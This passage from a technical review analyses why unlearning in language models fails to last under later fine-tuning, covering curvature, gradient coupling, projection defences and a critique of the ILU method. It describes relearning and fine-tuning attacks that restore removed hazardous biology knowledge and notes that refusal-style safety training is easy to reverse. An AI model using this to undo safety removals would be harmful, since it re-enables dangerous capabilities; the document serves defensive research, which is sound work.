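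Kodama and colleagues tested whether the networks had drifted back by chance by measuring what share of the movement during fine-tuning lay along the line of the original erasure. The averages were between 0.91 and 1.00, whereas random movement would give about 0.42 for a clause of four variables. They conclude that fine-tuning does not reverse the erasure by chance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the measure doesn't distinguish movement that undoes the erasure from movement that extends it. The variables in a clause also play interchangeable roles, so any training is likely to shift their weights by similar amounts, and this alone would push the share towards 1.

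During fine-tuning, the weights for clauses that had not been targeted for erasure moved about as far as the weights for the erased clause, and along the same line, which suggests a general repair. A student network trained to imitate the original only on the other clauses had no hidden knowledge of the missing clause, so fine-tuning on those other clauses never brought it back.

Opposition is more plausible when the later data is close to the removed material. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which training on related text can directly raise the probability of the removed knowledge because their gradients overlap, even if the text contains none of the deleted examples and unlearning did not damage the model. The account covers only knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, not in original training. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for cases where forget and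 retain material overlap, finds more recovery when the later data overlaps more with the unlearned data. But unlearning probably also does the most damage close to the forget set, so repair would produce the same pattern.

### Training time and the optimizer

The surviving fraction e^(−λt) depends on t, so how durable an unlearning update is depends on how much training follows it. In the example, the flat direction loses half of u at t ≈ 6.9, in a run about 14 times as long. Any positive curvature will eventually erase the update, but most people stop fine-tuning once the model does their task well enough. The formula also helps explain the very fast recoveries. If ten unrelated examples restore most of what unlearning suppressed, as in the experiments of Łucki and colleagues, the suppression must have been mainly in sharply curved directions.

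With a learning rate η, each discrete step multiplies the displacement along a direction by 1 − ηλ. The exponential approximates this well while ηλ is small. If ηλ is above 1, the steps overshoot the minimum, and if it is above 2, training diverges in that direction.

The choice of optimizer may matter more. Fine-tuning usually uses optimizers like Adam, which divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Weights with small gradients therefore move further than they would under plain gradient descent, which can erase the part of u in flat directions sooner. An optimizer that corrected fully for curvature would erase u at the same rate in every direction with any curvature, however slight. McKinney and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for their fine-tuning attacks, and in most cases 200 steps restored nearly all the performance on WMDP's biology questions.

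### Losses that are not quadratic

The Hessian of a real loss changes with the weights, which can turn training towards directions that looked safe at the start. The closest general counterpart to e^(−Ht) is the *training Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the starting weights. It maps a small initial displacement to the resulting displacement after training.

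*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) computes this matrix for a small network. An initial displacement shrinks in some directions, as the quadratic model predicts for curved directions, and stays about the same size in many others. It grows in a third set of directions, which cannot happen in a quadratic loss with a minimum. Later training might therefore amplify part of an unlearning update instead of erasing it. The paper studies training from a random start, so a fine-tuned language model could have very different proportions of these three kinds of direction.

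### Knowledge that returns by another route

Suppose all of u survives. The knowledge can still return through the second term of the displacement, as it did in the two-weight model.

*RepSelect* (2026) keeps the unlearning update out of the k directions in which a layer's inputs vary most. It argues that a LoRA attack of rank k or less whose input directions all lie among those k has zero overlap with the update and "cannot directly interfere" with it. This protects the update itself, but a change in those k directions could still raise the outputs that the update lowered.

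Something like this could happen if unlearning suppresses knowledge but leaves it intact. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each neuron pushed a model towards or away from the removed answers by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. After unlearning, the neurons that pushed towards the answers had lost little influence. The larger change was that other neurons now pushed against the answers. Later training could then restore the answers by weakening or bypassing the suppressing neurons.

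Their test of this on harmless data gave less clear results. They took models that had scored 0% on the removed facts and fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Accuracy on the removed facts rose to between 14% and 33% for the standard methods on Llama 3.2. Guessing gives about 33% on this test, so most of that rise could come from the models guessing differently. For gradient ascent on Qwen 2.5, accuracy reached 64%, which guessing doesn't explain.

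### Whether a direction can be flat and still effective

A direction can be flat for later tasks simply because moving along it changes nothing the model does. In that case it is no use for unlearning either. The work on the training Jacobian gives some reason to worry about this. When it restricted training to the directions that normally preserve an initial displacement, the network could not learn unless it had about 4,000 of them. About 1,000 of the directions in which displacements shrink, or 750 of those in which they grow, were enough for nearly normal results. Directions that training leaves alone seem to be poor places to change a network's behaviour. (This is compatible with the finding that training works without its few sharpest directions, because what remains includes many that curve moderately.)

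In the quadratic model, unlearning can be effective along a flat direction, but it has to move the weights further. The hardest case is a relearning attack on the forget set itself. Moving a distance s along a direction with curvature λ raises the error on this text by ½λs², so if unlearning has to raise it by 5, it must move a distance of 1 when the curvature is 10 and a distance of 10 when the curvature is 0.1. By t = 0.5, the attack has removed more than 99.9% of the added error in the sharp direction but only about 10% in the flat one. However, a model that has moved ten times as far is less likely to still be where the quadratic approximation holds, and it may have lost other abilities.

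McKinney and colleagues' method makes a trade of this kind. Its Gauss-Newton step multiplies the gradient for forgetting by the inverse of the retained text's curvature matrix, so it moves furthest where the model's predictions on retained text change least. If the gradient were equally large in the two example directions, the step would go 100 times as far along the flat one. A small constant added to the curvature keeps the step from becoming enormous. Fine-tuning on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, restored the competing models to their original scores on WMDP's biology questions, while the Gauss-Newton model resisted relearning best. But fine-tuning it on harmless biology papers brought the knowledge back, apparently because the update was flat enough for encyclopedia articles but too steep for biology papers.

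Whether any direction is both flat and effective has to be judged task by task. Unlearning how to make a pathogen more dangerous may be possible along directions that are flat for arithmetic, but it is much harder to see how it could be done along directions that are flat for all of virology.

### How continual learning differs

*Continual learning* studies networks that learn one task after another, and it has dealt with overlapping updates for decades. *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) attributed the loss of old learning to overlap between the network's internal representations and proposed reducing that overlap. The return of unlearned knowledge is much the same problem, in which the network loses the suppression it learned during unlearning.

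The usual remedies are harder to apply here because they constrain the *later* update. Gradient projection, the method of Saha, Garg and Roy, stores the input directions that earlier tasks used and removes them from every new training step. *FG-OrIU* (2026) applies orthogonality constraints to a series of unlearning requests, so that after each update the model can still recognize the classes it should. The same developer carries out every request and can impose the constraint each time. Even then, each request adds to the directions reserved for forgetting and leaves fewer for the remaining knowledge.

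A company that fine-tunes its model on customers' behalf has the same control. It could remove the part along u from every training step, or add u again afterwards, as McKinney and colleagues suggest. Neither is possible once the weights are public, because whoever downloads the model chooses the data, the learning rate and the stopping time. The developer can then only adjust the unlearning update itself, and has to do so before the later task exists, whereas in continual learning the old task is known when the new one arrives.

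*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* used A-GEM, a method from continual learning, to make each unlearning gradient orthogonal to the gradient on retained text. This helped, but not enough. A stricter rule, which changes a weight only if the two gradients have the same sign there, gave better results.

The quadratic model suggests why making u orthogonal to the gradient of the later loss is not enough to preserve it. If the original model is already at the minimum of the later loss, that gradient is zero and every update meets the condition, as with a forget loss that has converged. How much of u survives depends on the curvature of the later loss, which the developer has to estimate for tasks that someone else will choose.

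## Which later updates are plausible and how to estimate them

Since the developer can't know the later task in advance, unlearning can only be durable relative to some set 𝒟 of later updates. If F is the forget loss and ε is the amount of recovery the developer can tolerate, the condition is

$$F(\theta_1+d)-F(\theta_1)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } d \text{ in } \mathcal{D}.$$

Adding updates to the set can only make the condition harder to meet. Requiring the condition to hold for every update makes sense against attackers, who can try many updates and keep the one that works best. For ordinary customers, the average recovery over the set may be a better measure. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) minimizes an average of this kind.

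The obvious way to order later training is by how closely its data resembles the forget set:

1. Unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics.
2. Data with the same form as the forget set but other subjects, such as the same question about different people.
3. Data on the same topic, such as other facts about the same people.
4. Part of the forget set.
5. The whole forget set.

One would expect more recovery at each step down this list, but experiments have not always found it.

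### Form or topic

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration with data on the same topic. As *Rethinking Benign Relearning* recounts, they unlearned a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then fine-tuned the model on GPT-written descriptions of the characters. The descriptions contained only generic facts, such as Harry's date of birth, yet the model reproduced the passage again. The BLUR benchmark then sorted later data into three levels of relevance and found more recovery at higher levels. For Harry Potter, the lowest level was "lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text.

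*Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies two problems with that comparison. BLUR trained for one pass through each dataset, so the larger datasets got more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a score taken at the end can miss the peak. When the researchers gave each dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best score, most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared. Lorem ipsum restored the Harry Potter answers about as well as the character descriptions did. (The best score is the right measure for an attacker, who can stop at any point, but it overstates what a typical customer would see.)

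The same researchers then separated form from topic, using TOFU's invented authors. They made Llama 2 7B unlearn ten authors and tested it on questions that give an author's place and date of birth and ask for the full name. The same-topic relearning set contained all the other questions about those ten authors. The same-form set asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. The same-form set scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the same-topic set scored 0.23.

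After 50 steps of gradient ascent, relearning on the same-topic set brought back no names, even with many steps, while relearning on the same-form set brought them back within a few. The same-form set also worked better against NPO and against SCRUB, which uses the original model as a teacher. After SCRUB, it restored the names completely.

This contradicts the order above more than it appears to from the labels. The same-topic set was part of the forget set, and its questions and answers contained the authors' names. Yet training on those names restored less than training on retained data that had the right form.

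This seems to have happened because unlearning mostly suppressed the wrong words. The answers all begin nearly the same way ("The full name of the author is ..."), and during unlearning the model's error rose faster on this opening than on the name that follows. Relearning only had to restore the opening for the name to reappear. When the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions before unlearning, the similarity to the same-form set fell to 0.22 and the names stayed suppressed. Unlearning also took fewer steps, so the model kept more of its other knowledge.

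TOFU is an extreme case because its questions are so repetitive, and similarity of form explains the BLUR results less well. In similarity to the Harry Potter questions, the character descriptions score 0.189 and lorem ipsum scores 0.182. Two unrelated texts would probably score about the same, so this measure can't explain why fine-tuning on lorem ipsum restores anything. The fine-tuning more likely repairs general damage.

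### Coupling through gradients

Form and topic are rough guides to something more exact. Let s_f be the model's score for a removed fact, which is higher when the model states it more readily. Suppose the model trains for one step of size η on another example i, whose score s_i is still too low by an error r_i. With a squared-error loss, the step moves the weights by ηr_i∇s_i, so the score of the removed fact changes by

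$$\Delta s_f\approx \eta\,r_i\,k(f,i),\qquad k(f,i)=\nabla s_f\cdot\nabla s_i.$$

The quantity k is the *tangent kernel*, which measures how strongly the two examples are coupled through the model's weights. Training on an example restores the fact if the coupling is positive and the model still has some error on that example. Unlearning can create that error by damaging the model's performance on the example, which is how repair works. This is the earlier gradient condition, ∇F·d = 0, written out for a single example. It agrees with the TOFU experiment, where the gradients of the same-form set pointed in nearly the same direction as those of the test questions, while the gradients of the same-topic set were much less closely aligned with them.

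*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* extends the idea to models that generate text. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, each step pushes the model away from its current next-word distribution, π, and towards that of the training data, p. The push towards p restores removed knowledge if the new text is more strongly coupled to answers that contain the knowledge than to answers that don't.

The push away from π weakens the model's current answers when it is trained in related contexts, whatever the new data teaches. After unlearning, those answers are the replacements for the removed ones. The theory predicts a stronger effect when the model gives only a narrow range of answers, so a model trained to give one stock refusal should be easy to reverse. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* supports this, finding that safety training is far more vulnerable to same-form data than unlearning is. But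 the theory's own experiments are on safety training and the tone of text, and it doesn't cover methods like RMU that act on activations.

The coupling is easiest to see in a knowledge-graph embedding, which Fazel and colleagues study. Such a model stores facts in the form (Paris, capital of, France) and keeps a row of numbers for each entity and each relation. A fact's score depends on only three rows, so two facts are coupled only if they share a row.

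Fazel and colleagues made a model unlearn some facts in a graph, then continued training it on other true facts. As a control, they gave the same further training to a model retrained without the forgotten facts. Facts in a graph help to predict one another, so even the control learns to predict some of the forgotten ones. Fazel and colleagues count only the recovery beyond the control's gain, which they call leakage. In one test of GraphDPO, a recent unlearning method, the forgotten facts at first ranked almost as low as in the control. After further training, the leakage was about as large as the drop that unlearning had caused.

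The recovery came through the entity rows and hardly at all through the relation rows. This is the opposite of the TOFU result, if entities are loosely the topic of a fact and relations its form. Which data is dangerous seems to depend on what the unlearning changed, so no ranking based on the data alone will hold for all models.

Fazel and colleagues use the kernel to predict the whole response to later training in one formula:

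$$\Delta\theta=-\Phi^{\top}(\Phi\Phi^{\top}+\sigma I)^{-1}r.$$

The rows of Φ are the gradients of the later facts' scores, and r lists how much unlearning worsened each score. The constant σ is 1/t, where t is again the learning rate times the number of steps. In a direction with curvature λ, a fraction 1/(1 + λt) of the unlearning update survives. In the earlier example, with curvatures 10 and 0.1 and t = 0.5, this gives 17% and 95%, compared with 0.7% and 95% under gradient flow. The formula overestimates survival in sharp directions, but it ranks the two directions correctly.

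The method adjusts the unlearning so that the facts stay forgotten after this predicted response. Its leakage was 46–63% lower than that of the strongest earlier knowledge-graph method on one graph and 50–82% lower on another. The calculation would be much harder for language models, because almost every text depends on almost every weight.

### Why no unlearning is orthogonal to relearning the forget set

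The last update on the list is training on the forget set itself, which cannot be orthogonal to unlearning. Let g be the gradient of the model's error E on forget-set text. One step of unlearning by gradient ascent changes the weights by +ηg. One step of relearning from the same weights changes them by −ηg, so the cosine between the two updates is exactly −1.

After many steps the gradient has changed, but the conflict remains. If E is convex (curves upwards) along the line from the original model to the unlearned one, then its slope at the unlearned model satisfies

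$$g(\theta_1)\cdot u\;\ge\;E(\theta_1)-E(\theta_0).$$

The first relearning step is d = −ηg(θ₁), so u·d is at most −η times the amount by which unlearning raised the error. Therefore, u·d can be zero only if unlearning didn't raise the error.

A developer can still slow the reversal by moving the model further along flatter directions, as in the earlier quadratic example.

Real error functions are not convex everywhere, so unlearning might leave the model on a plateau where the gradient almost vanishes. Relearning would then start slowly, but this protection would last only until training moved the model off the plateau.

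### Stand-ins for the later update

For everything short of the forget set, the developer has to estimate the directions of later training from something available now.

| Stand-in | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients on retained data | Retained examples with correct answers | Tasks unlike the retained data |
| Gradients on a sample fine-tuning task | At least one plausible task | Tasks that use other directions |
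| Dominant activation directions | Text, but no answers | How strongly a task will use each direction |
| Simulated later training | Repeated training runs during unlearning | Data and settings outside the simulation |

Wang and colleagues use a sample task in their unlearning method. Simulation comes closest to the actual update but takes the most compute, and the closed formula for knowledge graphs is an attempt to get its benefits with less compute.

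Fazel and colleagues criticize estimates based on retained or forget data because later training often involves facts that were not in the model's training data. They therefore construct synthetic facts, each combining an entity, a relation it already has, and a partner that the original model scores as plausible. A language-model developer could do something similar with synthetic documents, though the range of possible documents is much wider.

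Activations have an advantage over gradients for estimating later updates. Each training example changes a layer's weights only along its own input direction, so the inputs limit how a later task can change that layer, whatever answers the task teaches. Xiao and colleagues use activations on forget-set text, and the variance of these activations drops sharply after the first few directions.

Other methods use retained text for the same purpose. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the main directions of the activations on harmless text and makes a LoRA update respond only to the part of the input outside those directions. The paper reports that the results hold up under changes to prompts and training settings, but neither change tests the effect of later training.

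*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* puts a limit on the disturbance. If the columns of H_R are the activations on retained text, the method keeps only directions in which the matrix H_R H_Rᵀ has an eigenvalue below a threshold γ. An update Δ restricted to these directions satisfies

$$\lVert \Delta H_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\gamma}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

A lower threshold protects retained text better but leaves fewer directions for unlearning. If the forget-set activations lie entirely in the protected directions, no permitted update can change them.

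The method also stores its update in a separate adapter. Anyone who has the weights can remove the adapter and restore the original model, unless the developer first merges the adapter into the layer before it.

### Whether protecting retained performance buys durability

Most of these projections exist to protect the model's other abilities. Zhou and colleagues give the clearest version for gradients, which they call geometric-disentanglement unlearning. At each step they collect gradients on retained data and remove the corresponding part of the forgetting gradient g_f:

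$$g_f^{\perp}=g_f-UU^{\top}Hg_f.$$

The columns of U span the retained gradients and are orthonormal under the H-weighted inner product. For example, with the ordinary inner product, if the only retained gradient is (1, 0) and the forgetting gradient is (3, 4), the projected gradient is (0, 4).

To first order, this step leaves the retained loss unchanged, and of all steps of the same length that do so, it lowers the forget loss the most. Curvature can still raise the retained loss by an amount proportional to the square of the step size.

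The guarantee holds only if H matches the optimizer. If the optimizer multiplies gradients by a matrix P, as Adam does, the retained loss changes by −ηg_rᵀPg_f^⊥, where g_r is the retained gradient. The projection makes this change zero if H = P. Zhou and colleagues use H = P in one experiment, but their general definition is H = PᵀP, which doesn't make the change exactly zero.

The projection takes little time or storage. In one test on a model with a billion weights, it added at most 3% to the running time, and storing a single retained direction for each weight matrix gave the same forgetting score as storing 32. On TOFU, adding the projection to existing methods improved retention of the other authors in 66 of 72 combinations of method, model size and forget-set size, but worsened forgetting in 21.

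On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the projection lowered accuracy for four of seven methods, by less than half a percentage point each. For WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent, the projection raised accuracy from 24.6% to 38.2%. But it also raised the MMLU score from 25.5%, which is about chance, to 55.0%, so WGA had looked successful only because it had severely damaged the model's general abilities.

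All these scores were measured right after unlearning, but there is also reason to expect some durability. If the retained loss were perfectly flat along the unlearning update, the update would survive any amount of training on retained data, as in the earlier limiting case.

In practice, the protection is imperfect because the retained gradient starts out close to zero, so the projection constrains the first steps very little. Once those steps have done some damage, the retained gradient points along the damage, and the projection can block more of it if the developer keeps recomputing the gradients. Even then, it protects only what the retained data covers, which can be narrow. McKinney and colleagues' update, for example, survived training on encyclopedia articles but not on biology papers.

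Fazel and colleagues used their knowledge graphs to test defences against relearning that were adapted from other kinds of network. None reduced recovery to the level of the retrained model, and those added to an existing unlearning method left most of that method's leakage. In their analysis, projecting out the retained gradients is a crude way to predict what will survive, because it rejects some directions completely and treats all the others as equally safe.

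Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, trained image generators to forget a class of images and then tried to restore it. Their method minimizes

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)+\beta\cos^2(g_r,g_f),$$

so it trains on retained images while pushing the retained and forget gradients towards a right angle. A variant, UNO-S, alternates this with gradient surgery, which trains on retained images after removing the part of each step that lies along the forget gradient.

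In the relearning test, each unlearned model was trained for 50 steps on 20 images from the forgotten class. The score is the change in the share of generated images that belong to that class, divided by the same change in a model retrained without the class. A score below 1 means the unlearned model learned the class more slowly than the retrained one.

| Method | Handwritten digit 1 (MNIST) | Faces labelled male (CelebA) |
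|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| Earlier method using latent features | 0.26 | 1.44 |

The dataset affected the results far more than the method did. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images, so the small differences between methods mean little, and the orthogonality penalty has no visible benefit. The slower relearning on MNIST suggests that the unlearned models were actively suppressing the digit, because a model that had only forgotten it should relearn it about as fast as a model never trained on it would learn it. Mandal and Gottwald instead interpret the MNIST results as a sign that the models forgot the digit. The CelebA results are easier to interpret, and they show that the models still held the information that unlearning was meant to remove.

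The attack was also a hard test for this penalty because it trained on forgotten images, for which orthogonality is impossible. Making the two gradients orthogonal should stop training on *retained* images from restoring the forgotten class, so continued training on retained images would have tested the penalty more directly.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning

Which later updates are plausible depends on the training method as well as the data. The 500 LoRA updates to Mistral-7B share 16 or fewer directions per layer, which is encouraging because a developer could estimate such directions from published adapters. However, this result covers only LoRA on one model, and full fine-tuning may change the weights in other directions.

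At the start of training the two must differ. In the LoRA product BA, B usually starts at zero. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, one step of plain gradient descent gives

$$\Delta W_{\text{full}}=-\eta\,G,\qquad \Delta W_{\text{LoRA}}=-\eta\,GA^{\top}A.$$

LoRA keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the rows of A, which are random at first. With rank 8 and 4,096 input directions, that part contains on average about 0.2% of the gradient's squared length. Later steps also train A, so its rows can adapt to the data.

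*Rethinking Benign Relearning* finds that LoRA restores the removed names faster and more effectively than full fine-tuning, although one might expect slower recovery from the argument above. LoRA may reverse unlearning through different weight changes, and a test limited to full fine-tuning would underestimate the risk.

Reinforcement learning differs more fundamentally because it raises the probability of the model's own high-reward answers rather than training it to copy outside ones. If the unlearned model never produces the removed knowledge, training can't reward it directly. Training could still repair damaged abilities that the knowledge depends on, since an update on one answer affects others through the same coupling.

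The evidence so far gives little indication of how often this happens. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* assumes supervised fine-tuning in its account of benign relearning, and the relearning experiments on TOFU used it too. A developer can't infer from these results whether unlearning will survive a customer's reinforcement learning, even on harmless tasks.

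## Penalizing sensitivity to a sample fine-tuning task

Wang and colleagues use a sample fine-tuning task to stand in for later training. Their method, *invariant LLM unlearning* (ILU), adds a penalty to an existing unlearning objective, such as NPO's or RMU's, to make the unlearned model less sensitive to fine-tuning on that task. They hope this will also make it less sensitive to fine-tuning on other tasks. ILU does well in their tests, and they attribute this to the angle between unlearning and later training, though the penalty itself has little to do with that angle.

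### Where the penalty comes from

The idea comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which addresses classifiers that rely on misleading clues. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a classifier can learn to tell the animals apart by the background and then misclassify a cow on a beach. The method divides the training data into *environments*, such as photographs from different countries, where the link between animal and background varies in strength. It then looks for features, such as the animal's shape, for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

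Finding such features directly means solving one optimization problem inside another, so the method uses a shortcut. It multiplies the model's outputs by a number w, fixed at 1, and calculates how fast the error in each environment would change if w moved. If 1 is the best multiplier in every environment, all these rates are zero. Training minimizes the error plus a penalty on the squared rates.

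Wang and colleagues treat a later fine-tuning task as an environment and put the unlearning objective L where the error was. With one sample task S, ILU minimizes

$$L(\theta)+\mu\,q(\theta)^2,\qquad q(\theta)=\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell_S(w f_\theta)\right|_{w=1}.$$

Here f_θ is the output of the model with weights θ, ℓ_S is its loss on the sample task, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The default sample task is the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, because they are unrelated to the biology the model is supposed to unlearn.

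### What the penalty measures

In a language model, the outputs to multiply are the *logits*, the raw scores z_k that the model converts into a probability p_k for each possible next token. A larger w makes the model more confident in the tokens it already prefers, and a smaller w makes it less confident. If y is the correct token and the loss is the usual −log p_y, the derivative works out as

$$q=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k p_k z_k - z_y\Big].$$

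This is the average logit under the model's own probabilities minus the logit of the correct token, averaged over the sample task.

Suppose a model always chooses between two tokens with logits 2 and 0, so it gives the first a probability of 88%. Its average logit, weighted by probability, is 1.76. Subtracting the correct token's logit gives a difference of −0.24 when the first token is correct and 1.76 when the second is. These differences average to zero if the first token is correct 88% of the time. The penalty is therefore zero when the model's confidence matches its accuracy, in the sense that scaling all its logits up or down would not reduce the loss. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) finds that a stronger penalty improves the match between confidence and accuracy on images from a new environment.

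In each training step, the model processes a batch of forget-set and retain-set text, which gives L, and a batch of 48 GSM8K problems, which gives q. The optimizer then moves the weights down the total gradient, ∇L + 2μq∇q. The penalty term scales with q, so it stays small while the model's confidence on mathematics is about right and grows if unlearning disturbs that confidence. Although the step doesn't simulate any fine-tuning, ILU took 118 minutes on Llama 3 8B, compared with 15 for NPO alone, probably because of the extra mathematics problems.

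### A different orthogonality condition

The penalty contains neither u nor d. It constrains a single derivative, taken with respect to a number that isn't one of the model's weights. The training settings in the paper's appendix add no constraint on angles. The README of the official code repository, OPTML-Group's *Unlearn-ILU*, doesn't describe one either, though it describes the code as unfinished.

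The penalty does impose an orthogonality condition, but a different one. For a linear model with weights v and error R, Arjovsky and colleagues show that the weights must be orthogonal to the gradient of the error in every environment, so v·∇R(v) = 0.

Much the same holds for the last layer of a language model. Multiplying the logits by w has the same effect as multiplying the last weight matrix W by w, so q is the inner product of W and the loss gradient for W. If q is zero, the first step of plain gradient descent on the sample task changes W in a direction orthogonal to W. This condition doesn't involve u, and standard RMU doesn't change the last layer, so its u is zero there.

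In a small linear model, the penalty can be zero even though later training undoes everything. Let the model have two weights v and a loss on the sample task of

$$\ell_S=\tfrac12\lVert v-(2,0)\rVert^2.$$

The original model is at the minimum, (2, 0), and unlearning moves it to (1, 1), so u = (−1, 1). The gradient at (1, 1) is also (−1, 1), and its inner product with v = (1, 1) is zero, so ILU's penalty is zero. But fine-tuning on the sample task moves the model straight back to (2, 0), so the later update is d = (1, −1) = −u.

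Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as keeping the model stationary under fine-tuning. That would require the whole gradient on the sample task to be zero, which is one condition for each of seven billion weights, but the penalty imposes only one condition in total.

Useless models can satisfy that condition too. A model that gives every token the same logit has a penalty of zero whatever the correct answers are. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the error term to rule out such models, but ILU has no error term for GSM8K, so only the retain loss, computed on Wikipedia articles, can rule them out.

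The penalty may also act partly as ordinary training on the sample task. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) shows that, for a yes-or-no classifier with one environment and one example, the gradient of the full objective is the ordinary training gradient times a coefficient that can be negative. ILU keeps only the penalty, which by the same calculation raises the probability of the right answer if it is below 50% or above 78%, and lowers it in between. With real batches the effect is less regular, because the whole batch shares one value of q.

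### The measured angles

Wang and colleagues' explanation of why ILU works relies on task vectors, which researchers have used to edit models since *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). The team compared NPO with and without the GSM8K penalty and measured three cosines for each.

| Pair of weight changes | NPO | NPO with ILU |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning update, and fine-tuning of the original model | −0.92 | −0.64 |
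| Unlearning update, and fine-tuning of the unlearned model (u and d) | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning of the original model, and of the unlearned model | 0.16 | 0.36 |

ILU's unlearning update is nearly orthogonal only to the fine-tuning that follows unlearning (0.09). It still points largely against the direction in which fine-tuning would move the original model (−0.64).

The paper doesn't report the lengths of the updates, so the cosines alone don't give the fraction of u that survived. If u and d were equally long, later training would have undone 41% of NPO's update and extended ILU's by 9%.

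The last row of the table doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' account. ILU passes their sign test for resilience, but they also say that a cosine of zero or more between the later update and ordinary fine-tuning shows a shift towards recovery. By that standard, ILU has shifted further than NPO. The standard is weak, since fine-tuning on a new task ought to resemble fine-tuning on that task from another starting point. On the repair explanation, ILU's higher cosine is a good sign, because it suggests that more of the later update goes towards learning the new task and less towards undoing damage.

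NPO's cosine of 0.16 is hardly a separate finding, because the cosines of the other two pairs (−0.92 and −0.41) geometrically restrict it to between 0.02 and 0.73.

The −0.92 is surprising. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), which uses task vectors to remove the effect of bad training labels, compared its vectors with later fine-tuning on clean data and found cosines of about −0.1 in some experiments and nearly zero in others. According to *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), the original task-vector experiments also used tasks that were almost orthogonal. Wang and colleagues call GSM8K unrelated to WMDP, meaning that their task vectors have a cosine near zero. If NPO simply reversed the WMDP task vector, its update would also be nearly orthogonal to GSM8K fine-tuning. So either NPO does something quite different, such as damaging the model generally, or the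 −0.92 comes from a task other than GSM8K. Wang and colleagues don't name the later task they used to compute the cosines.

### Results after fine-tuning on six tasks

The main experiment removes biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B and then fine-tunes the model separately on each of six tasks until its accuracy levels off. Besides GSM8K and AGNews, the tasks are judging the tone of film reviews (SST-2), working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and spotting duplicate questions (QQP).

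*Forget quality* is 1 minus the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, so a model that guesses scores 0.75. *Robust accuracy* is the average forget quality a quarter of the way through fine-tuning, halfway through and at the end, so a higher value means that less of the unlearned knowledge has returned. *Fine-tuning accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the new task.

| Method | Forget quality before fine-tuning | Average robust accuracy | Average fine-tuning accuracy |
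|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.36 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 82.4% |
| RMU with ILU (GSM8K) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 82.3% |
| RMU with ILU (three tasks) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 81.9% |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 80.3% |
| NPO with ILU (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 81.2% |
| NPO with ILU (three tasks) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 81.0% |

ILU makes RMU's unlearning much more durable. RMU started at 0.68 with or without ILU, but during fine-tuning it lost about four fifths of its effect without ILU and about a tenth with it.

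About half of the gain for NPO, from 0.47 to 0.56, comes from suppressing more knowledge before fine-tuning, when forget quality was already 0.56 with ILU and 0.52 without it. The unlearning with ILU lasted through fine-tuning but was incomplete, since the model still answered 44% of the biology questions correctly, well above chance. The comparison is cleaner on Llama 3 8B, because both versions started at 0.73. Robust accuracy was 0.61 for NPO and 0.70 for NPO with ILU, the same as for a much slower method that trains against simulated attacks.

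The fine-tuning accuracies matter because a model can also resist relearning by being bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Not All Change Is Damage*. While learning to sort news stories, a defended model regained only 0.3 points on removed TOFU facts, compared with 2.9 points for an ordinary unlearned model. But it reached only 78.9% on the news task, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary model. They credit ILU with testing both resistance to relearning and the ability to learn new tasks. On Zephyr, ILU preserves fine-tuning accuracy on average, though with RMU it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on AGNews and 1.6 on WinoGrande and raised it by 1.4 on film reviews. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the loss smoother and therefore easier to fine-tune on, but they don't measure its smoothness.

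The contrast looks even starker on MUSE-News, where a model has to forget BBC articles. NPO cut the score for word-for-word memory from 58.4 to 2.5, but fine-tuning on WinoGrande brought it back to 57.3. With ILU, the score stayed at 0 after the same fine-tuning. (Wang and colleagues write that ILU's score remains at 0 after every task, but their table gives 0.5 after GSM8K and 2.1 after QQP.) However, the ILU model also learned WinoGrande much less well, reaching 59.0% compared with 67.4% for the NPO model. Guessing gives 50% because each question has two options, so the ILU model's gain over chance was only about half as large. Some of the protection in this run may therefore simply reflect less learning.

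ILU's results were less impressive on knowledge of the articles' content. Before fine-tuning, the ILU model scored 47.0 on this measure, worse than NPO's 40.8. After fine-tuning on WinoGrande, it scored 48.7 and NPO scored 65.0, but after fine-tuning on film reviews, both scored 44.1.

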